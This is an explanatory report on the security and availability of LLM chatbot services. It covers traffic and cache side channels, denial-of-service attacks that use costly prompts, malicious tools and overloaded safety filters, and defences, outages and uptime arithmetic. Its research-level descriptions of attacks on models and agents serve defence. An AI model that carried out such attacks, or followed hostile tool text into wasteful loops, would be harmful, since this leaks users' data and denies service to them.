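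The attacker in this test knows every question the user might ask. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, the best accuracy for each of the three methods they tested was between 18.8% and 40%. They also trained the classifier on a separate list of 50 common diseases and counted its answer as correct if the disease it chose had similar symptoms to the real one. It was right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. The classifier always chooses something from its list, so it gives a false alarm when a user asks about anything else.

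An ordinary user can exploit speculative decoding too. REST, one of the methods tested, takes its guesses from a store of existing text. When several tokens arrive together, the user knows that the store contains that sequence. Wei and colleagues filled the store with 120,000 public conversations and extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. A provider that filled the store with its customers' chats could leak them to other customers, so the store should contain only public text.

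Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that attackers can also use such differences in running time to slow down a service.

### Padding, batching and false packets

A provider can hide token lengths by adding random characters to each packet (padding). It can also send several tokens at a time (batching) or mix in packets with no real content. The following results come from McDonald and Bar Or for topic detection and from Wei and colleagues for identifying one of 50 questions. The topic detection score combines precision and recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%.

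| Defence | Attack | Score without defence | Score with defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic detection, GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Five tokens per packet | Topic detection, GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| False packets | Topic detection, GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
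| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | One of 50 questions, REST | 100% | 27% | Five to eight times the text data |
| 20 decoding steps per packet | One of 50 questions, REST | 100% | 52% | Longer gaps between pieces of text |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | One of 50 questions, REST | 100% | 2% | 230 times the text data |

The topic detection results look poor partly because GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But two of Alibaba's models already sent four to five tokens at a time, and the classifier still identified a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and the classifier's projected precision on it was only 0.4% even at 5% recall, so nearly every flag would have been wrong.

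Small batches add little delay. At 20 milliseconds per token, five tokens arrive every tenth of a second. Switching off streaming hides the individual tokens completely, but users see nothing until the answer is finished, which can take minutes for a long one.

Padding every packet to the same size was the only defence that reduced the question-guessing attack to chance. The 230-fold increase in data applies only to the text of the answer, which is tiny, so an answer of 100 tokens would take up at most about 100 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The extra data would matter more to a provider with millions of users than to any one of them. Padding also leaves the timing of the packets visible. Sending them at a constant rate would hide the timing, but it uses more bandwidth and delays the text.

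Cloudflare added random padding soon after learning of the 2024 attack. It put the extra characters in a separate field of each message, so customers didn't have to change their programs. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft also used random padding. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

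Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service no longer practical. Even a score of 92.9% can come with many false alarms. In the main experiment, the same service scored 93.4% without padding, and the projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%. At that precision, an observer would have had to sort through more than 40 flagged conversations to find one about money laundering. Microsoft's judgment is therefore plausible for the attacks it tested, though better classifiers or more training data could change that.

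Users can partly protect themselves. Microsoft recommends avoiding highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, turning off streaming where possible and using a VPN, which sends traffic through an additional encrypted connection. The VPN operator can still observe the traffic, so a VPN mainly helps against someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the user's internet provider.

### Timing a shared prompt cache

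Another side channel requires only an ordinary account, not access to anyone's network traffic. With prompt caching, a server keeps the KV cache from one request and reuses it when another request starts with exactly the same text. This shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. If all customers share one cache, an unusually short delay suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

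Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for cache sharing between accounts in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another and measured the response time. Because the letters were random, no other customer could have sent the same opening by chance. They compared 250 of these response times with 250 for entirely new prompts. A test cost less than nine dollars.

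They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache across all customers for at least one model. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure were among the seven, each for a text-embedding model. OpenAI and Anthropic shared their chat models' caches only within a customer's organization, as their documentation stated.

A single response time is imperfect evidence of caching. Averaged over all levels of recall, precision was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The fastest responses almost always came from the cache, so an attacker who counted only those would get few false positives but miss many cached prompts. Accuracy was fairly stable for prompts above roughly 1,000 tokens but fell to chance for very short ones, so the attack wouldn't reveal that somebody had asked a one-line question about a disease.

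The attacker learns only that somebody reused a particular text, and has to know or guess that text beforehand. A competitor who has extracted a long system prompt from the lamp shop's chatbot could in principle check whether it is real by sending it to the same provider and timing the response. Recovering an unknown prompt token by token is much harder. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token, and a single wrong guess makes all later guesses useless. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own first attempt may put the guess in the cache. The researchers think an attack might be easier on a standard form in which only a name or a diagnosis varies.

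Separate caches for each customer prevent this leak. Gu and colleagues expect them to keep most of the gain in speed, since different customers rarely send the same long opening, but they didn't measure this. The lamp shop would lose little, because every request from its chatbot starts with the shop's own system prompt, which would be in the shop's cache. A provider could instead keep the shared cache and delay fast responses until they take as long as uncached ones. This would still save computing time, but customers would lose the gain in speed.

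Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

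## Denial of service by flooding and by expensive requests

An attacker may have no interest in the lamp shop's customer records and simply want its chatbot to stop answering. A server can do only a certain amount of work per second, and the load on it is

load = requests per second × work per request.

An attacker can overload a server by flooding it with a very large number of requests, each of which may look ordinary. The attacker can also send a few requests that each force the server to do far more work than usual. A limit on the number of requests helps against flooding but does little against the second method.

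### Floods

A flood usually comes from many computers at once, which makes it a distributed denial-of-service attack, so blocking one address hardly helps. During ChatGPT outages in November 2023, OpenAI reported an abnormal traffic pattern that resembled such an attack. In January 2025, DeepSeek temporarily restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Neither company's notice gave traffic figures. DeepSeek's chatbot had also just become extremely popular, so outsiders can't tell how much of its load came from attackers rather than new users.

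A flood can stop a chatbot without reaching the model. Gu and colleagues explain in their survey of latency attacks that a classical flood exhausts network capacity or the server's available connections. Operators respond by filtering traffic, limiting request rates and keeping spare capacity. These measures work the same way for a chatbot as for any other website.

### How a single request becomes expensive

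*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the sponge examples of 2021 among the first attacks that use expensive requests. Sponge examples are inputs that make a neural network use much more energy and time than usual. The inputs can be short and look harmless, so they often pass filters that check only the number and size of requests. Gu and colleagues compare them to an older trick in which a short text makes a badly designed search pattern try a huge number of combinations.

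The simplest way to make a chatbot do more work is to make its answer long, since every token takes time to generate. Li and colleagues built an automated search for 20-token prompts that produce very long answers. The search needs only the length of each answer, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. In the examples they priced, finding a prompt cost between 2 and 44 cents.

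They then attacked their own server, which ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards. They sent ten hostile prompts a minute, a rate that many commercial services allow. At first, no card used more than 4 gigabytes of memory. After 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the busiest card used 8 gigabytes, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

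A large provider has far more memory than this server. The introduction to *ThinkTrap* also reports a hundredfold delay on a machine with 16 chips, but the detailed results come from machines with four and eight. The prompts transferred poorly to four unrelated models, where most prompts produced fewer than 800 tokens, so an attacker would probably have to search for new prompts for each target.

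Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. An attacker can lengthen this reasoning while the final answer stays correct, so the user notices only a delay. The OverThink attack (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this by placing an unrelated hard problem in a document that the chatbot retrieves. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack but put the problem in the user's question. On a set of tasks that require a tool, Qwen-3-32B produced an average of 8,743 tokens per question, up from 638 without the attack. Llama 3.3 70B produced only 389, up from 260.

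In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) found text that makes a model express doubt about its reasoning and keep checking it. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, its average answer grew from 423.5 to 13,345.8 tokens, or 31.5 times the normal length. This result required access to the model's weights, but a version of the attack that works without them still reached 7,846.9 tokens. The larger QwQ-32B was much less susceptible, and its answers grew from 991.4 to 3,298.4 tokens.

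Users of the smaller model would have noticed this attack. The share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because the model often reached its length limit before giving a final answer. Miao and colleagues also ran the model as a local service that received 20 requests a minute. When two of the 20 were attacks, unfinished requests piled up, and the time to first token roughly doubled or tripled.

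### Filling the server's memory

A long answer doesn't necessarily delay anyone except the person who asked for it. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Like most such programs, vLLM uses continuous batching, which means the server admits a new request as soon as one in the batch finishes, without waiting for the rest. A very long answer therefore occupies one place in the batch while the server keeps processing other users' requests in the remaining places.

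Wang and colleagues tested one of the stronger attacks on answer length, making between half and three-quarters of the requests hostile. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Their later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly because the chip had to read more cached text from memory at every step.

This protection depends on free memory. In the example at the start of this report, a server's KV cache had room for about fifteen conversations of 8,000 tokens each. An attacker who keeps fifteen such conversations running leaves no room for anyone else. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, every later request waits, including short ones that would fit.

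In Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack, long requests first fill the server's memory. A small additional request can then force the server to interrupt a conversation and remove its data from the cache. To resume the conversation, the server must recompute the data or copy it back from slower memory. A few tokens from the attacker can therefore make the server recompute thousands. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the delays between tokens in the answers to ordinary requests, much as an eavesdropper can learn from packet timing.

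On a single 48-gigabyte chip running Qwen3-8B, the attack raised other users' average time to first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds. With Gemma3-12B, the average rose from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds. At the token prices the researchers assumed, each attack cost about 70 cents.

The older attacks that lengthen answers did better in these tests than the researchers' label "largely ineffective" suggests. On a third model, one of them caused an average wait of 13.29 seconds, compared with 5.31 seconds for the basic version of Fill and Squeeze. Long answers can fill the memory even if the attacker doesn't track how full it is. Filling the memory probably matters more than timing the requests cleverly. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight chips and kept the attack at the same strength, ordinary users were no longer seriously affected.

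### Tools and safety filters

A limit on the length of each answer doesn't limit the length of a whole task. Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot looks up deliveries with a courier company's tool, and Ana asks where her lamp is. A malicious tool could return a request for more information that makes the chatbot write a long text, and repeat this several times before giving the correct delivery date. Ana gets the right answer, but the shop pays for all the text in between.

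Zhou and colleagues tested such a tool on six models in a simulator. Mistral Large produced an average of 57,255 tokens per task with the malicious tool, compared with 87 with the normal version. It still solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with 83.8% normally. An unrelated job on the same machines ran about 39% more slowly during the attack. The tests covered only simple requests that needed a single tool, so the results may differ in a commercial product.

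Safety filters can also become a bottleneck, especially those that use a language model to reason about each action before an agent takes it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight models, hostile text in the material an agent reads made these filters' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length did. If several agents share one filter, a slow check on one agent's action can delay the others.

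### Comparing the published factors

The amplification factor is the resources a hostile request uses divided by the resources a comparable ordinary request uses. Researchers measure resource use in different ways, so comparing their factors doesn't show which attacks are more dangerous.

| Attack | Quantity compared | Setting | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkTrap | Memory used on the busiest card, before and after 80 prompts | Llama model, 8 billion parameters, four cards | About 2 |
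| OverThink, as repeated by Zhou and colleagues | Tokens per question | Qwen-3-32B, tool tasks | About 14 |
| Chatter Attack | Tokens per answer | DeepSeek-trained model, 7 billion parameters, school mathematics | 31.5 |
| From Shield to Target | Length of a filter's reasoning | Eight models, harmless text of equal length as baseline | 13–63 |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Tokens per task | Mistral Large, simulated tools | 658 |
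| Fill and Squeeze | Other users' time to first token | Gemma3-12B, one chip | About 740 |

ThinkTrap has the smallest factor in the table, but it made a server fail. The factor of 658 is so large partly because Mistral Large normally needed only 87 tokens. In the same study, Seed-32B went from 1,298 tokens to 85,037 on another set of tasks, a factor of only about 66, although it produced more text than Mistral Large. Only the figure for Fill and Squeeze directly measures how long other people had to wait.

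*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure, the number of tokens produced divided by the size of the model's context window. Its stronger attack averaged 2.70 on the model Phi-3. For a model with a window of 4,000 tokens, a score of 2.70 would mean an answer of 10,800 tokens, which is 108 times as long as an ordinary answer of 100 tokens.

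### When expensive requests become an outage

An amplification factor usually describes one stage of the work, such as generating text or running the filter. Suppose that stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack makes it take A times as long. The other stages still take 1 − f of the original time, and the attacked stage now takes fA. The total time therefore grows by a factor of

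(1 − f) + fA = 1 + f(A − 1).

If generating the answer takes 80% of a request's time and an attack makes that step take ten times as long, the whole request takes 1 + 0.8 × 9, or 8.2, times as long. A request that normally takes two seconds would take about 16. If a filter normally takes 10% of the time and an attack makes it take 63 times as long, the whole request takes 7.2 times as long. The same attack on a filter that normally takes 1% of the time would add only 62% to the total time.

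A response time of 16 seconds may be acceptable for a research assistant but useless for a voice assistant. Gu and colleagues list other conditions that determine whether extra work makes a service fail. A time limit may stop the request early, unfinished work may accumulate, and the delay may spread to other users through shared machines. It also matters what the software does when an answer arrives too late. Most studies measure only the extra work inside the model, so it remains unclear whether a service would fail under these conditions.

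A simple queue shows how a few requests can delay everyone. Imagine a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. An ordinary request takes one unit of time. Requests arrive at random, on average one every two units, so the server is busy half the time. A standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait before the server starts on a request:

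W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

Here λ is the number of arrivals per unit of time, S is the time a request takes, E[S²] is the average of S², and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. With only ordinary requests, λ and ρ are both 0.5, E[S²] is 1, and the average wait is 0.5 units.

Now suppose that 2% of the requests take 50 units each. The average request takes 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.98 units. Since a request arrives every two units, the server is busy 99% of the time. The average of the squared times rises to 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2,500, or 50.98, and the average wait rises to about 1,275 units.

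If one unit is two seconds, enough for an answer of 100 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the average wait rises from one second to about 42 minutes. The queue would take days to reach this long-run average, so an hour-long attack would cause shorter waits. If 3% of the requests were hostile, work would arrive faster than the server could do it, and the queue would keep growing until customers gave up or the software failed.

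An attacker could also keep the server busy 99% of the time by flooding it with ordinary requests, but would have to send almost as many as all the customers combined. The average wait would then be only about 50 units. Expensive requests cause longer waits even when the server is no busier, because each one blocks it for a long time while other requests wait.

The example exaggerates the danger for a typical chatbot, since real servers batch requests and don't make everyone wait for one long answer. It is more accurate for a full server, where the KV cache has no free space and new requests have to queue until a running one finishes. The waits in the Fill and Squeeze tests came mostly from this queue.

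### Limits on the work a request can cause

The most direct defence is to limit the length of answers. In the queue example, cutting off every request after 10 units reduces the average wait from about 1,275 units to about 1.8. Hostile requests still take ten times as long as ordinary ones, but the server is now busy only 59% of the time. At two seconds per unit, the limit is about 1,000 tokens, which is enough to answer most questions about lamps.

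A limit of this size doesn't help if the server is too weak to handle the remaining work. Li and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference on the four graphics cards. The service still slowed down considerably with a limit of 256 tokens and stayed stable only with 128, about the length of a short paragraph. An operator therefore has to test its own machines to choose a limit. A chatbot that solves mathematics problems or writes reports also needs to give much longer answers than one that helps a shop's customers.

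The limit must also apply to the work the server does. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. They propose work budgets, which bound the work before the server does it. If the lamp shop's software only cuts every visible answer to 300 words, the model may still have written 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. For a chatbot, a work budget could cover hidden reasoning, tool calls and the safety filter as well as the final answer.

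Zhou and colleagues tested a defense that limits tokens and tool calls per session. The limits capped how much the attack could use, but it usually used all they allowed. If a normal task takes 500 tokens and the budget is 5,000, an attacker can still make each task use about ten times as many tokens. A tighter budget reduces this waste but also cuts off more legitimate work.

A safety filter with a token budget may run out of tokens before reaching a verdict, and the software must then either allow the action unchecked or block it. *From Shield to Target* points out that allowing it gives attackers a way around the filter, while blocking it denies service to legitimate users. Blocking is clearly safer for an action such as sending Ana's address to an outsider, but the shop could let through an answer about opening hours.

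Operators can also try to recognize hostile requests. Li and colleagues tested a detector that stops answers with repeated four-token sequences. The long answers varied their wording, so the server still collapsed after a few dozen hostile prompts. The detector also slowed the service even before the attack took effect. The monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 3% of the tool attacks. The extra steps looked like part of the task, and the texts contained none of the harmful content that safety monitors are designed to detect. Limits on work are a more dependable defence because they don't depend on identifying the attacker.

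### Limits on users and separate queues

Many services restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute. This stops a simple flood from one account, but ten requests a minute were enough to overload Li and colleagues' server. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, ten requests can produce 327,680 tokens, compared with 1,000 for ten ordinary answers of 100 tokens each. A per-user token budget therefore limits the server's load much better than a request limit.

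To protect the KV cache, the budget should also limit how much memory a customer's requests occupy at once. Wang and colleagues expect such a quota to prevent one customer from filling the cache, if the quota is well below the server's capacity. An attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. The provider can make this harder by applying one quota to all accounts that share a payment method or belong to the same organization. The lamp shop has less information about its visitors, especially if they can use the chatbot without logging in.

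Isolation means preventing one user's work from holding up everyone else's. In the queue example, the shop could send all 50-unit requests to a second server. Ordinary requests would then wait slightly less than 0.5 units, as they did before the attack. But the software usually can't tell in advance how long an answer will be, so it can let each request run for a while, then pause it to run others.

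Li and colleagues tested this approach on a server with eight chips and a model with 70 billion parameters. Each request could generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before going to the back of the queue. The service kept running during an attack by a single user, but legitimate requests for long answers took much longer because the server kept interrupting them. Several attackers working together could still fill the queue.

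Other scheduling rules either let a short request pass a large one that doesn't yet fit in memory or divide capacity evenly among customers. Wang and colleagues expect these rules to remove most of the waiting at the front of the queue. The rules wouldn't free the memory that hostile requests already occupy, so answers could still arrive slowly.

These defences work best together, because limits on each request restrict what one account can do, while fair scheduling limits how much many long requests can affect other users. But the evidence comes from simulators and the researchers' own servers, and no test described here covers a complete commercial service. Gu and colleagues list the availability of whole systems as an open problem.

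### Paying to stay online

Autoscaling, which automatically rents more computers when demand rises, helps against both floods and expensive requests if more machines are available and start quickly enough. In the queue example, doubling the server's speed would cut the average wait during the attack from about 1,275 units to about 6. But if the attacker then raised the share of hostile requests from 2% to 6%, the wait would climb back to about 630, even though the operator would be paying for twice the capacity.

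If the operator keeps adding machines, the attacker may never cause an outage but can run up a ruinous bill. The lamp shop faces the same problem if it pays for its model by the token. At $1.50 per million output tokens, one of the prices Wang and colleagues use, 10,000 tasks of 87 tokens each cost $1.31. With the malicious tool Zhou and colleagues tested, 10,000 tasks would cost about $859, plus the charge for the text the model reads.

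The shop can set a spending limit, but an attacker who uses it up still causes an outage, because the chatbot stops answering customers. With a daily limit, service returns the next morning, whereas a monthly limit could keep the chatbot offline for weeks. Separate budgets for each customer make it harder for one person to use up the whole allowance, and an early alert gives staff time to remove a faulty tool before the money runs out.

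## Outages without an attacker

A chatbot can go down without an attack if an engineer installs a faulty update, a supplier fails, or more customers arrive than the chips can serve. The effect on the servers can be much the same as in an attack. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's own monitoring software flooded its servers with requests that took a lot of computing to handle.

### A monitoring tool that stopped ChatGPT

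OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the computers, and a data plane, where the models answer users. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), OpenAI's post-mortem on an outage, describes how the control planes failed.

On 10 December, engineers installed a new monitoring tool on a test cluster and saw no problem. The next day, between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, they installed it on all clusters. The tool made every computer send requests to its cluster's control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of computers, the total load grows as the square of that number, so a cluster ten times as large has a hundred times the load. The engineers had checked how much processing power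 and memory the tool used, but not how it affected the control plane.

The models could have run for a while without the control plane, but the programs around them find each other through DNS, a directory of addresses that depended on the control plane. Each computer kept a temporary copy of the addresses it had looked up, so little seemed wrong at first and the installation continued. Over the next 20 minutes the copies expired, and the computers had to look up the addresses again, which added to the load.

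Engineers received alerts at 3:13 and had identified the cause by 3:16, just as the first users were affected. They needed the control plane to remove the tool, but the overload had locked them out of it. They worked in parallel to make the clusters smaller, block new administrative requests and add control-plane servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36. Some others stayed slow because many programs were restarting and downloading their files at once. ChatGPT fully recovered at 7:01 and the last of OpenAI's models at 7:38.

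### Too few chips

Six months later, OpenAI lost part of its computing capacity. Its models run on GPUs, specialized chips that are expensive to keep idle as spares. At 11:36 p.m. on 9 June 2025, a routine update restarted the program that manages network connections on many GPU servers. The restart conflicted with another networking program and deleted the servers' routes, which tell a computer where to send data, so the servers could no longer communicate with the rest of the system.

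At 1:45 a.m., about 5% of requests were failing while OpenAI redistributed the work. Engineers began reinstalling the affected servers at 2:00. Over the next six hours, error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase, but those hours are daytime in Europe, so demand was probably rising. Full service returned at 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the update. The outage lasted longer because OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly.

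A modest loss of chips can cause a serious shortage. If the chips are busy 80% of the time and a quarter of them fail, the rest would have to be busy 107% of the time (0.8 / 0.75), so the queue would keep growing. A one-third rise in demand would have the same effect even if no chips failed. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, limited server capacity made it hard for users to get access, and chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had underestimated interest, according to TechInformed.

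Outages are much shorter when engineers can undo a faulty change at once. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a routing rule that sent chat requests to the wrong servers on 24 June 2025. Most of these requests failed, but only for 13 minutes, because the engineers could simply remove the rule.

### When a supplier fails

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, a company that filters out attacks and unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, much of its network failed. ChatGPT was among the sites that became inaccessible, according to *Post-Mortem*, an online article about the outage. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, observed that Cloudflare's servers still responded, but with error messages.

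Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Every five minutes, a database query produced a list of the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognize bots. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. After the change, duplicates pushed the list past that limit, and the software crashed.

At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad lists alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail too. They stopped the bad lists at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. Then a backlog of login attempts, many of them retries, overloaded Cloudflare's control panel from about 14:40 to 15:30.

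Automatic retries can make such a backlog much worse. A program that retries each failed request three times can send four times the normal number of requests while the service is recovering. Programs can reduce this load by waiting longer after each failure and varying the delay so they don't all retry together.

A supplier's failure can also disable one function in several chatbots. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reports that on 12 November 2026, both Claude and ChatGPT had trouble with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which let them use a customer's Microsoft services. Anthropic attributed its problem to a Microsoft failure. A customer who switched from Claude to ChatGPT that day might still have been unable to search their mail.

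The next day Claude itself had two outages, each lasting at least two hours. Anthropic did not attribute them to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*.

### How often chatbots fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages and incidents that three companies reported on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The data comes from eight services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The records begin in February 2021 for OpenAI's API and in 2023 for the chatbots.

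The time between failures runs from the start of one incident to the start of the next. The time to resolve runs from the first status report of an incident until the company declares it over. Some incidents were minor and caused no recorded outage.

| Service | Time between failures, median / mean | Time to resolve, median / mean | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.04 / 4.01 days | 1.32 / 3.64 hours | 99.66% |
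| Claude | 1.74 / 4.79 days | 0.93 / 3.16 hours | 99.84% |
| OpenAI API | 1.99 / 5.64 days | 1.23 / 2.56 hours | 99.82% |
| Anthropic API | 2.09 / 5.22 days | 0.77 / 2.81 hours | 99.92% |
| Character.AI | 3.94 / 8.74 days | 1.00 / 3.95 hours | 99.59% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. The claim about failure frequency depends on which average is used. The median gap between failures was longer for ChatGPT, but the mean gap was longer for Claude. The study also reports a longer mean gap for OpenAI as a company (8.48 days) than for Anthropic (5.22 days), but OpenAI's figure includes two services that failed less often, the image generator DALL·E and a test page for developers. The finding about recovery is firmer, since the mean and median recovery times were both longer for ChatGPT.

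Anthropic's services tended to fail together. Nearly 72% of its incidents affected all three of its services studied, while only 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services studied. Better separation between services could therefore have kept some of Anthropic's failures from spreading.

For most services, the largest part of the recovery time came after engineers applied a fix, while they checked that it worked. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a fix for a Claude outage after 18 minutes, but the service didn't look normal again for another hour, according to the outage tracker IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Two days later, ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to the tracker's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

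All the figures from Chu and colleagues depend on what the companies chose to report. During a ChatGPT outage in April 2024, complaints on the website Downdetector rose at about 17:30, but OpenAI's official record started at 17:56, so the recorded time to resolve leaves out nearly half an hour of the outage. About 12% of incident reports appeared only after the problem was over. Only 6% included a post-mortem, so the study can show how often the companies reported failures but provides little information about their causes.

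### What 99.9% uptime means

Uptime, or availability, is the share of time a service works. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. The 13-minute routing error alone would have used almost a third of that.

A chatbot usually needs several components to work at once. The lamp shop's customers might depend on its website, login system, order database, network provider and model. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at the same time

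0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%, of the time.

This allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days, although no single component is down for more than 43 minutes.

Published uptime figures can also make partial outages look smaller than they were. In the data Chu and colleagues used, a minute of partial outage, which affects a relatively small share of users, counts as 0.3 minutes of downtime. The daily availability is

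1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) / 1,440.

A partial outage counts as 30% of a full one, so a partial outage lasting all day gives an availability of 70%. If partial outages counted in full, ChatGPT's average availability would fall from 99.66% to about 99.36%. Neither figure shows what a particular customer experienced, since that customer may have had no trouble during an outage or been shut out for all of it.

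For the 90 days up to early September 2026, OpenAI reported uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.94% for its APIs, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website and 99.5% for its API. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates that this amounts to nearly eight hours without service for ChatGPT and about 13 for Claude's website. If the companies still discount partial outages in the same way, ChatGPT's eight hours could represent up to 26 hours of partial outage.

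ChatGPT's uptime was almost the same as in the earlier study, while Claude's was clearly lower. But 90 days is a short period, and the companies may have changed how they calculate uptime.

### When a second provider helps

The lamp shop could rent a second model and switch to it whenever the first fails. Suppose it normally uses Claude's API, with 99.5% uptime, and falls back on OpenAI's, with 99.94%. If failures are independent and switching is instant, both are down only

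0.005 × 0.0006 = 0.000003, or 0.0003%, of the time.

Over 30 days, the expected downtime from the models would fall from 3.6 hours to about eight seconds. But if both connections pass through one network provider with 99.9% uptime, the shop would still lose about 43 minutes to that provider's outages.

Backups can fail together. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an earlier outage in which the same maintenance disabled both copies of a database that its services needed for reading data. At the peak, 75% of requests to ChatGPT failed.

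Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between failures at different companies and suggest using one as a backup for another. But in their figures, ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days in its record and on 24% (7 of 29) of the days when Claude had one. Seven days is a small number, and the overlap may be partly because both companies reported more failures on weekdays. Still, a shop shouldn't rely on the eight-second estimate.

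On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. According to Notebookcheck, Claude's longer incident that day lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, and ChatGPT's outage lasted from 14:58 to 16:55. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Grok failed at 13:30 and was down for more than three and a half hours. The three outages therefore overlapped for 78 minutes. Google reported no general outage of its chatbot Gemini. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several companies, blamed its own problems that day on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

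The companies' explanations don't establish a common cause. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic cited infrastructure problems. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners". Anthropic may be one of them, since it had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says it isn't clear which partners the outage affected.

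ITPro also mentions speculation that users of Grok and Claude had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't support this, but enough customers switching at once could overload a backup provider. The lamp shop would therefore need guaranteed capacity with a second provider as well as an account.

### When a different model answers

A fallback model may answer promptly but behave differently from the model the shop used to write and test its system prompt. It may interpret the returns policy differently or, judging by the extraction tests described earlier, reveal the refund ceiling more easily. The shop also has to send customers' data to a second company, which needs permission to handle it. The first answer after the switch takes longer because that company's servers have no KV cache for the conversation.

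Switching models in the middle of a task is riskier. Suppose the first model sends the shop's software a request to refund Ana, but the connection fails before the software confirms the payment. The second model may send the request again. The shop can prevent a double payment by giving each refund a unique number and having its software process each number only once.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, warns that a server can return a corrupted answer with "200 OK", the standard web code for success. A monitor that counts only error codes would record this as uptime. The catalogue also describes how badly designed switching between providers can cause retry storms, in which repeated requests spread the overload.

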